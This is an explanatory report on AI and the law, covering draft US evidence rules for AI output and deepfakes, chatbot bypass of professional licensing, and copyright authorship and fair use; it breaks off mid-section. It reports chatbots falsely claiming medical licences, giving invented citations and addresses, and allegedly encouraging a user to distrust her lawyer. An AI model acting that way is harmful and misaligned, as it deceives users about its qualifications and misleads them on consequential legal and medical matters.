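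The revised text in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, is meant to close this gap. It covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The prosecution would have to show that the match helps the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied in this case. It would ordinarily need to call an expert to explain the system, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests with a low error rate. It would also have to notify the defence in advance.

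A note attached to the draft lists factors for judges to consider, including whether developers trained the system on people like those in the case and whether anyone validated it under similar conditions. Good results on passport photographs, for example, would only weakly support a match from a blurry ceiling camera.

The committee had asked to publish an earlier version in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against publication in the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafters. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 gave unqualified support, 27 called for changes and 27 were opposed. Many commenters thought the original phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. Some feared that a rule about evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to use experts.

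Rule 707 would do nothing about a cloned voice, because a person who offers one says it is a real voice.

### Draft Rule 901(c): a test for alleged deepfakes

Under the draft rule for deepfakes, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If the party does so, the judge admits the item only if the side offering it shows that it is more likely than not authentic. The challenger must normally give notice before trial.

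In a hypothetical case, a builder sues a café owner for $40,000 and offers a 40-second recording of a phone call in which a voice that sounds like hers agrees to pay for extra work. She says the call never happened.

Under present law, the builder's bookkeeper testifies that he has spoken to the owner dozens of times and recognises the voice. This testimony satisfies Rule 901, so the judge lets the jury hear the recording. The owner can deny the call, hire an expert and question the bookkeeper. The jury, not the judge, then decides whether the recording is genuine.

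Under the draft, the owner raises the matter before trial. If she only asserts that the recording is a deepfake, the judge inquires no further, and the recording comes in as it would today. But if her phone company's records show no call that day and the builder can produce only a copy of the recording, the judge might well find that a reasonable person could conclude it was fabricated. The builder must then persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not genuine. According to the committee's note, testimony from a witness who knows the voice won't ordinarily be enough.

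Suppose the owner's evidence leaves the judge thinking there is a 40% chance the recording is genuine. The bookkeeper would recognise the owner's real voice 95% of the time. If the alternative were a clumsy human impression that would fool her 10% of the time, her testimony that she recognises the voice would raise the chance to 86%. If the alternative is a good AI clone that would fool her 80% of the time, the same testimony raises it only to 44%, even though she is just as honest and knows the voice just as well.

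To get past 50%, the builder needs evidence about the file or the events around it. The original on his phone would help, as would a text message sent that evening thanking the owner for agreeing. If he succeeds, the owner may still tell the jury that the recording is fake. If he fails, the jury never hears the recording, even though a reasonable jury might have believed it.

The builder could be telling the truth and still lose. Perhaps the owner called through a messaging app, which wouldn't appear in the phone company's records, and the builder has since replaced his phone. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, argues that whoever holds a file's history will have the advantage. In a dispute between a person and a bank, that would usually be the bank.

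### The arguments over the draft

The minutes of the committee's May 2026 meeting, attached to Furman's report, record much disagreement. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represented the Justice Department, asked how anyone could make the initial showing if AI fakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts the committee's rules, acknowledged the difficulty but thought that circumstances, such as the device a file came from, could supply the evidence. Brinsa reports a later list by Capra that includes missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and known use of AI tools by the party offering the item. By Brinsa's count, at most two of its eight entries concern anything a person could see or hear in the item itself.

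Capra's answer works when the challenger can examine the file. A defendant who receives a copy of a copy and has no money for an expert may know that a recording is fake but have only a denial to offer. Furman suggested that a defendant's sworn statement that he is not the person in the video might be enough. Capra replied that a judge would still have to find it sufficient. If a sworn denial is enough, almost any defendant can force the government to prove a genuine video twice, but if it isn't, the rule gives little help to the people with the fewest resources.

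Shapiro also thought that the rule might encourage parties to raise deepfake claims, which would delay trials and lead the government to hire experts routinely. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, asked why the rule should cover only AI fakes when courts have dealt with other forgeries for years. Furman answered that deepfakes are easy to make and hard to detect, and that a recording of somebody doing something has an outsized effect on a jury. His answer is reasonable for audio and video but weaker for a forged invoice, which the draft would cover if the forger used generative AI, but not if they used Microsoft Word.

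The draft does little directly about the liar's dividend, and its note relies instead on powers that judges already have. In a 2019 case the note cites, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In another, from 2021, a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence after its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Judges can control what lawyers say, but they can't do much about a juror who already distrusts every video.

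### Whether people can tell

Whether the present system works depends largely on how well people can spot a fake. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested this by asking 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages into authentic and AI-generated. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports that they did slightly but significantly worse than chance overall.

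| Type of item | Accuracy | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting fakes as genuine |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting fakes as genuine |
| Video | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fake |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fake |

Legal training gave no advantage. Participants were most confident about the type of item they judged worst, so a juror's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

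The direction of the mistakes matters as much as the accuracy. If half of a set of audio clips are fake, someone who calls 70% of clips genuine whatever they hear will be right about half the time, but will accept 70% of the fakes and reject 30% of the real ones. In the café dispute, such a juror would lean towards the builder. If the participants judged police body-camera footage, their habits would favour the person claiming tampering.

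These results weaken the case for Rule 901(c) as well as for the present rule. Part of the argument for the draft is that it moves the decision from jurors to a judge, who sees many such disputes and can learn from them. If judges are no better than anyone else at detecting fakes by eye and ear, the move helps only if they consider other evidence. The three researchers accept this and would have courts routinely consider technical screening, the file's origin and who had handled it, without treating any single tool as decisive. They would also make the initial challenge easier, so that a specific, articulable reason for suspecting AI would be enough to make the other side prove authenticity. That would partly meet Shapiro's objection about undetectable fakes, but it would give her more reason to worry about delay.

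The experiment overstates the danger in one respect, because participants judged each item in isolation, while jurors also hear witnesses, see related documents and learn who stood to gain. It may also mislead about which mistake would do more harm. If 10 of every 1,000 videos offered in court were fake, jurors who believed every video would make 10 mistakes, while jurors who rejected 30% of the genuine ones would make nearly 300. In practice, nobody would challenge most videos, so jurors would have no reason to doubt them. But as long as fakes are rare, general suspicion could do much more harm than general trust.

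Technical detection may not make up for what people miss. On 15 October 2026 the committee opened its meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Anderson also pointed out that watermarks differ from one company to the next, which rules out a single check that works for all of them. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Both work on labelling AI media, and Brinsa notes that their warnings also support the kind of solution their companies are building, but still regards the warnings as honest. The warnings are predictions, but Capra had told the committee in May that the companies themselves couldn't find a reliable detector.

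### What has turned up in court

The best-known deepfake case so far is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness in a video had a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitches. She concluded the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. This appears to be the first time a judge caught someone offering a deepfake video as authentic testimony.

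Mendones can support either side. An attentive judge spotted the fake video without any special rule and punished the people who offered it, so the existing system worked. But she spotted it because it was poorly made and visibly twitched, and later fakes may not have such flaws.

In a more troubling Texas case that Brinsa describes, a confidential informant gave the federal government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to another person's indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, so the case is better evidence about how courts handle fakes than about how often people use AI to make them.

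Courts also disagree about what to do with a deepfake claim. Capra told the committee about a New York appeal court that excluded a video. The dissent complained that the majority had made the party offering the video prove it wasn't a deepfake. A federal court in Virginia held that a witness's testimony was enough to admit a different video, despite a credible challenge. The facts differed, so both outcomes may be right, but Capra thought Rule 901(c) would change each of them.

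### Fifteen judges

The main argument against alarm is that few disputes over deepfakes have reached judges. Furman's report gives this as the reason for not amending Rule 901 yet. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges in January 2026, and 931 (45%) replied. Fifteen of them (1.6%) said a litigant had challenged an item of evidence as a deepfake, and most of the fifteen had seen this only once.

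Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI Deception*, written after the committee's 2025 meeting, also says that the feared "tsunami" of deepfakes had not arrived, and suggests that lawyers' ethical rules may be part of the reason. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools to deal with deepfakes, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. Committee members who want to wait also point out that offering fabricated evidence is a crime.

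The survey counted challenges, not fakes. If 20 judges each reported one challenge, there might have been 20 fakes, and opponents caught them all. Or there might have been 400 fakes, of which opponents noticed 10, while the other 10 challenges came from people trying to discredit genuine recordings. Both cases would produce the same survey results.

However, some kinds of fake are unlikely to go unnoticed. The café owner knows whether she made that call, and if the recording is a clone, she and her lawyer have a strong reason to tell the judge. A low count of challenges is therefore fairly good evidence that few people are offering fake recordings of their opponents in federal trials.

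The argument is much weaker where nobody on the other side knows the truth. An insurer can't tell from memory whether a photograph of a flooded kitchen is real, and a benefits office can't tell whether a doctor wrote a particular letter. It also doesn't apply to defendants who never appear in court, or to people indicted on evidence they haven't yet seen. The survey covered only photographs, video and audio, so it would have missed a fake medical report.

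It also covered only federal judges, while state courts hear most cases. Brinsa mentions a Virginia state judge who told Law.com that family cases had become a hotbed for fabricated images. This is plausible because the stakes are personal, many people have no lawyer, and one parent often has plenty of photographs and recordings of the other to work from. The National Center for State Courts knew of no confirmed case of a lawyer knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence, but people who represent themselves don't face the professional penalties that deter lawyers.

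Researchers could get a better count by taking a random sample of exhibits from closed cases, including undisputed ones, and tracing each back to the device or office it supposedly came from. They would fail to trace many genuine items, so the number of untraced exhibits would be an upper limit on the number of fakes. The Justice Department has been preparing a more modest project, a survey of administrative law judges, who decide matters such as disability claims. It asks about many kinds of fabricated evidence and whether it matters to judges how somebody made it. These judges' hearings involve many people without lawyers and a lot of paperwork, so they are probably a better place to look for fakes than federal trials.

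### What the rule-makers decided

The committee has been cautious from the start. It considered a version of Rule 901(c) in November 2024, as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* recounts, and in May 2025 chose to keep a draft in reserve. In May 2026 it again held back Rule 901(c), along with the revised Rule 707, so that members could hear from technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn.

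The October meeting in Boston included the experts but apparently didn't produce a rule. Five days later, Brinsa described Rule 901(c) as a working draft that the committee had not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, despite vivid examples of the risks. Furman had said in May that Rule 901(c) couldn't take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer. The committee didn't publish it, so December 2029 now looks like the earliest date. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put Rule 707 more than three years away.

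Judges can already do part of what the proposed Rule 901(c) would require. In the survey, 82% of the judges who had not yet faced a deepfake challenge said they would want some initial showing before considering one. But they can't easily apply the higher standard that would follow, because Rule 901 currently sets a lower one. A judge who thinks a recording is probably fake must still, in most cases, let the jury hear it.

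Canada has a similarly low bar but places more weight on where a file came from. Under the Canada Evidence Act, which governs criminal trials, a party offering an electronic document needs only evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what it purports to be. The party must also satisfy the best evidence rule, usually by showing that the computer system that recorded or stored the document was working properly. That wouldn't exclude a cloned voice saved on a working phone. But Canadian appeal courts also review how trial judges use the evidence after admitting it. In *R. v. Aslami* (2021), the Ontario Court of Appeal set aside convictions that depended heavily on text and social media messages, and told trial judges to evaluate such evidence rigorously because it is so easy to fake.

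The appeal court could do this because the trial judge had decided the case alone and given reasons, which showed how little the messages had been tested. An American jury gives no reasons, so if it believes a cloned voice, an appeal court cannot see why.

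## The view that professional licensing gives way first

A licensing board sees only the people it licenses and the cases reported to it, whereas a court sees the filings and recordings that cause it trouble. A great deal of legal or medical advice could therefore move to chatbots without adding to the board's work. Those who worry about licensing think this shift is already happening, and it requires no rule change. None of them ranks licensing against the courts or copyright.

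### What a licence does

Clients find legal advice hard to judge, even afterwards. A tenant who loses an eviction case can't easily tell whether she had a bad lawyer or a weak case. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, call such services "credence goods", and much medical treatment is also a credence good. Licensing deals with this problem by checking the seller. Lawyers and doctors must pass exams and answer to a board. They also owe clients a duty of care, so a client can sue over careless work, and they must keep what clients tell them confidential. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Credible, Not Always Correct* that clients therefore don't have to work out for themselves whether the advice is sound.

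Rules against unauthorised practice bar people without a licence from doing the reserved work. In the United States it is illegal, and in some states a felony, for someone without a licence to apply legal knowledge to another person's particular circumstances. Publishing a book about eviction law is legal, but a neighbour who reads a tenant's eviction notice and tells her which defence to plead may well be breaking the rules. The tenant can write the same defence herself, because people are allowed to represent themselves.

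The rules on who may practise law have changed before. Kalish (2026) notes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that an 1842 New Hampshire statute let any citizen over 21 practise law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave the same right to every voter.

### Repeal and bypass

A licensing rule can lose its force through formal repeal, when a legislature or court removes or narrows it, or through bypass, when the rule remains law but people get their advice from sources it doesn't reach in practice. Unlike repeal, bypass has no specific date, and a licensing board may not notice it. Once bypass is widespread, it counts as failure, even if every lawyer is still busy.

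Whether chatbot use counts as bypassing licensing depends on what people would have done without it. Owens and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that 92% of the civil legal problems of low-income Americans get no legal help or not enough. Suppose lawyers deal properly with the other 8 of every 100 problems, and people now take 40 of the 92 to a chatbot. Lawyers have lost no clients and the bar gets no extra complaints, but lawyers now handle only 8 of the 48 problems that get either proper legal help or a chatbot's advice. It would be stronger evidence that licensing is failing if a smaller number of people used chatbots when they would otherwise have hired a lawyer, because licensing wasn't doing much for the people with those 40 problems before.

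### The evidence for bypass

The best evidence would be a survey asking people with legal or health problems whom they consulted and whom they would have consulted otherwise. The figures behind the bypass argument are less direct. The strongest one in law is the Stanford estimate that 72% of this year's complaints by self-represented people in Santa Clara County showed signs of AI. That suggests AI drafting has become normal among people who sue without a lawyer there, but the county includes much of Silicon Valley, and the figure excludes people whose problems never reached court.

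Owens and colleagues searched six Reddit forums, three about law and three about AI tools, for first-person accounts of using a chatbot on a real legal problem between January 2023 and January 2026, and found 153. In 77%, the person had used AI to draft something, such as a demand letter or a court filing. Only 17% reported checking the output independently by asking another model, looking at an authoritative source or consulting a professional. In about 20%, the person asked other Reddit users about the chatbot's advice early enough for their replies to make a difference. The two groups may overlap, so between 63% and 80% of the accounts mention neither kind of check. Some people probably checked without saying so, and the share who did not check could therefore be below 63%.

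Reddit is an uneven substitute for a licensed professional. Posts in the AI forums drew more reactions than posts in the legal forums (an average of 38.4 compared with 2.5), but two-thirds of the reactions in the legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in the AI forums.

Among people who reported a clear result, those who were happy with it outnumbered those who were not by about 20 to 1. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a letter in legal form. The ratio is weak evidence that the advice was good, because people who lost may not post about it, and some who got bad advice won't have found out yet. Another user nearly failed to serve papers on a defendant after relying on a court address that the model had invented. The number of accounts rose from 17 in 2023 to 89 in 2025, but this is little evidence of how common the practice is outside Reddit.

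The available counts for health are cruder. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) concerns Character.AI, a site where more than 20 million people a month talk to invented characters. One character, "Emilie", which the site described as a doctor of psychiatry, had about 45,500 user interactions by April 2026. These can't be counted as patients, because one person can account for many interactions and some users were surely playing a game.

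### Enforcement against chatbots that claim a licence

Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI on 1 May 2026 under its Medical Practice Act, which lets the state seek an injunction without showing that anyone suffered harm. A state investigator had told Emilie, a Character.AI chatbot, that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Its replies mentioned depression, offered an assessment and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number.

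The following month, White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reported that journalists at Spotlight PA had obtained false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers from chatbots on five other sites. A month is too short for one lawsuit to change an industry, but this one also targets only false claims to hold a licence. A company can probably easily stop its chatbot from making those claims, and the chatbot can then give the same advice after saying "I'm not a doctor". Enforcing the rule against false claims protects people from deception but does little to keep licensing from being bypassed.

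### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In a federal case in Illinois, the insurer Nippon Life goes further and claims that ChatGPT's advice was itself unauthorised practice. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024. According to Nippon's allegations, as Kalish recounts them, she asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it, and he told her the release she had signed ruled this out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT said he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, including one with an invented citation.

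Nippon is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports. OpenAI also argues that software that predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's other claims require. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

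Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for saying that ChatGPT doesn't practise law while describing it as a helpful tool that advances access to justice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since a legal textbook is also helpful without practising law. But the comparison is weak because a textbook doesn't read a client's letters and tell her that her lawyer misled her. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool and showed intent in how it trained the model.

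The purpose of the licensing rule fits this case awkwardly. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court said the rule protected clients from the "unskillfulness of pretenders", but here the complaint comes from the client's opponent, not the client. The advice may still have hurt her, since she gave up her lawyers to pursue a motion that the court denied. Nippon's choice of statute is also odd. It sued under an older law aimed at unlicensed individuals, although Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, which Kalish calls the obvious fit.

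If the judge decides that neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI practises law, companies would have a strong argument for offering legal advice by chatbot in Illinois. But a federal trial judge's reading of a state law wouldn't bind Illinois courts, and someone could still sue under the 1917 law. If Nippon wins on this point, OpenAI might have to limit what ChatGPT drafts for people in the state. The judge could also avoid the question. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the claims about interference and abuse of process require only a finding that the system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone else, not a decision on whether AI can practise law.

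In several health cases, the people who received the advice or their families are suing, which is much closer to what licensing is for. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a suit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers another, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. Courts may well decide these cases as ordinary negligence or product defect claims, without ruling on licences.

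### State laws on AI therapy

While courts consider the old rules, legislatures have been writing new ones, mostly about therapy, where the formal rule is getting stronger. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Five of the seven acted in 2026, and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) notes that the bans rely largely on the states' power to license mental health professionals.

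The laws described as bans on AI therapy prohibit quite different things. Vermont prohibits AI systems from delivering mental health services independently. Tennessee prohibits people from developing or deploying an AI system that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional, which does not cover a system that offers comfort without claiming to be one. Illinois, which acted in August 2025, prohibits anyone from using AI to make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000, but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative and support work. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state regulator's announcement, lists protecting patients and protecting the jobs of human providers among the law's benefits.

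It is less clear how far these laws change what people use. Earkick, which makes a chatbot in the form of a cartoon panda, told reporters that much of the Illinois law was "very muddy", and it has not limited access there, according to Newsday. It did stop using therapy and medical terms; its website had described the panda as an "empathetic AI counselor". Utah's 2025 law instead allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them, according to Quartz (2026).

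### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has also gone further than any other state in letting AI do a doctor's job. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). This is in effect a reversible repeal of those laws for one company and one task. The system can't start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

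In Doctronic's Utah pilot, doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, according to Healthesystems. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so they disagreed with about 6.5 renewals in every 100 requests. If each of the 1,000 patients made one request and these rates held, about 65 renewals that a doctor would have questioned would reach a pharmacy before a doctor reviewed them.

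That doesn't mean there were 65 dangerous mistakes, because doctors also disagree with each other. A better comparison would be how often a second doctor questions a renewal that the first approved. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the AI prescribing pilot. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that doctors were still checking every recommendation, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports. That is true only of the first phase. The dispute shows how a licensing board can lose control of its field without being abolished, because another office in the same government can decide when the board's rules apply. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled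 that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Legal services in Utah and Arizona

Some US states began relaxing their rules on legal services before the recent surge in AI use. Utah set up a regulatory sandbox, in which approved organisations work under relaxed rules while regulators watch the effects. The sandbox can waive the rules against unauthorised practice and the limits on who may own a law firm. Arizona removed its limits on who may own a law firm and share its fees. Curl and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2025 the number of authorised organisations rose from 19 to 136 in Arizona and fell from 39 to 11 in Utah.

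Only Utah's figure is much evidence about unauthorised practice, since Arizona's reform mainly concerns who can invest in a law firm. Utah's figure is evidence against a move towards repeal. Lawyers and commerce groups had petitioned both states' supreme courts to limit the schemes. Utah's court raised the eligibility requirements for its sandbox, though the sandbox's regulator had received only 20 complaints in total.

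The earlier forecasting question about AI legal advice counts only state statutes, so it would miss changes made in other ways. Supreme courts control the rules on legal services in Utah and Arizona, and Utah relaxed its prescription rules by contract. The question should therefore also count court rules and official waivers. Even with that wording, Utah's retreat makes a "yes" by 2028 look unlikely.

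### The three bottlenecks

Curl and colleagues make the most developed case for expecting slower change. Their essay is part of a project called "AI as Normal Technology", which emphasises the social and organisational limits on what AI changes. They argue that three bottlenecks will, by default, keep AI from helping people get the legal results they want at lower cost.

Regulation comes first in their account. More than 70% of defendants in US debt collection cases lose by default because they never respond, although New York has a tick-box form for responding. Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to help people fill in the form and asked a federal court to protect the volunteers from the rules on unauthorised practice of law. A judge agreed, but an appeal court threw out the order because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. LegalZoom, which automates legal documents,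 has faced repeated suits over unauthorised practice since 2011 and has had to change its business. Developers who fear similar suits may keep their AI tools from giving legal advice.

The next bottleneck is the adversarial process. Lawsuits often depend on which side has the better work, so neither may gain if both produce more. Curl and colleagues compare this with the arrival of digital documents, which could have made it cheaper to exchange evidence before trial but also gave lawyers more material to fight over. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on why costs rose is limited.

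Human involvement is the last limit. However quickly AI drafts a contract or a brief, the parties still need time to understand the contract and a judge needs time to decide the case. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that their wish to keep people involved is a value judgement.

The essay's argument about results is stronger than its argument about access. The rules on unauthorised practice bind organisations that, like Upsolve, build a tool for a legal purpose and worry about being sued. The rules do much less to stop someone from pasting a debt collector's letter into ChatGPT. People in the Reddit accounts were already getting their drafts.

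The outcomes in the same accounts give the essay some support. Half of the 18 people in dispute with an unrepresented individual reported a good outcome, compared with about a quarter of the 31 whose opponent had a lawyer. The numbers are small, and the second group may have had harder cases. But the difference fits the essay's view, as does the earlier finding that federal complaints with signs of AI writing were more likely to end in dismissal. So people could bypass lawyers on a large scale and still lose to opponents who have them.

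The essay also describes how widespread bypassing of licensing rules could lead to their repeal. Uber and Airbnb grew partly by accepting fines and becoming so common that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise them. General-purpose chatbots could follow the same path. They are harder to ban than Uber, whose cars a regulator could keep off the road, because legal advice is only one of their many uses.

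### Why the three professions may differ

The main difference between law, medicine and therapy is whether a customer eventually reaches a step that only a licensed person can take.

| Profession | What a chatbot can provide | Step that still needs a licence | Recent official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Advice, letters and court papers for people acting for themselves | Representing someone else in court | Utah shrank its sandbox |
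| Medicine | Explanations and treatment advice | Most prescriptions, and procedures such as surgery | Utah waived its rules for one company's renewals |
| Therapy | Supportive conversation | None that the user must pass through | Seven states restricted AI therapy |

In law, licensing is likely to give way first for advice and drafting. A court must accept papers from a self-represented tenant whether she wrote them alone or with ChatGPT, so nobody checks for a licence when she files them. Licensing is likely to last longer for representing other people in court, because the judge can see who is appearing for them.

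Medical licensing holds where a pharmacist or hospital enforces it. A chatbot can recommend an antibiotic, but the pharmacist still needs a valid prescription, so licensing there will probably give way only where officials choose to relax it, as in Utah. Patients can stop taking a drug without a prescription, however, so this protection did not block the alleged advice in the epilepsy case.

Therapy has the strictest new laws but the weakest barrier to AI, since most of the service is conversation. States can act against a company that advertises AI therapy, because the advertisement is public. They can do much less when someone describes their panic attacks to a general-purpose chatbot that isn't advertised as therapy. Licensing may therefore survive as a rule about what companies can sell, while many of the conversations it was meant to govern happen with general-purpose chatbots.

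## The view that copyright gives way first

Newspapers, publishers and film studios have sued AI companies over copyright early and at great expense, because they have lawyers and a lot to lose. Their disputes involve the doctrines of authorship, which determines who, if anyone, owns what a machine makes, and fair use, which determines whether a company may train a model on other people's works without permission. A court could settle either doctrine and leave the other open.

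The case for putting copyright first is that AI companies had copied huge numbers of protected works before any court could decide whether that was lawful. But the publishers, unions and law professors who argue about copyright don't compare it with court capacity, evidence or licensing.

### Who owns what a machine makes

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In 2019 he applied to register the copyright. He named the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* (2026). The US Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author.

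On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. It gave no reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). A refusal to hear a case doesn't endorse the ruling below. The Court could still take up the human-author rule in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

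*Thaler v. Perlmutter* was easier than most disputes will be, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture on its own. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court refused to consider this because he hadn't argued it before the Office. The court therefore didn't decide how much a person must do to become the author of a work made with AI. *Can AI Author Copyrightable Work?* (Greenberg and Ganir, 2026) describes the ruling as denying protection to AI art "without meaningful human contribution", and most future disputes will probably be about which contributions are meaningful.

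When a work mixes human and AI-generated material, the Copyright Office registers only what a person contributed, and applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. In 2023 the Office protected the text of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from the image generator Midjourney, and the way the author had selected and arranged the pictures, but not the pictures themselves. In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the output of current systems to make the user its author.

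Suppose a woman writes a children's book, generates 12 illustrations from prompts and substantially repaints one of them. She would own the copyright in the text, the arrangement and her repainting. A rival publisher could use the other 11 pictures in its own book, but it couldn't reprint her book.

The strain on authorship is mostly a problem of evidence, because the rule is reasonably clear but it can be difficult to find out who made what. Copyright arises as soon as somebody writes or records a work, so nobody inspects most works, and the Copyright Office largely relies on what applicants tell it. People who sell AI-generated pictures have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, while someone who copies an illustrator's work has a reason to claim that a machine made the original, much as a defendant might call a genuine video a deepfake.

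### The four factors of fair use

Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors, which Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) lists:

- The purpose and character of the use. It helps the copier if the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original.
- The nature of the copied work. Novels get more protection than factual writing.
- The amount copied, and how important that part is.
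- The effect on the market for the original and on its value. This can include licences the owner might have sold.

A judge doesn't simply count how many factors favour each side. In practice the first and fourth usually matter most.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied the factors to companies that had trained language models on books. William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and two days later Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in the case against ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company.

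| Factor | Anthropic (training) | Meta | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Anthropic | For Meta | Against ROSS |
| Nature of the work | Against Anthropic | Against Meta | For ROSS (trial judge) |
| Amount | For Anthropic | For Meta | For ROSS (trial judge) |
| Market effect | For Anthropic | For Meta, for lack of evidence | Against ROSS |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Both California judges found training highly transformative because the models learned from the books in order to produce new text. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* describes the models in these rulings as not substantially reproducing the content they trained on. The second factor favoured the authors because the books were expressive works. The companies had copied whole books, but the judges thought this was reasonable for training.

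Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic had acquired its books. He found that scanning the millions of printed books it had bought was fair use, but that downloading books from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library was not. The finding on pirated books led to the $1.5 billion settlement.

### The ruling against ROSS

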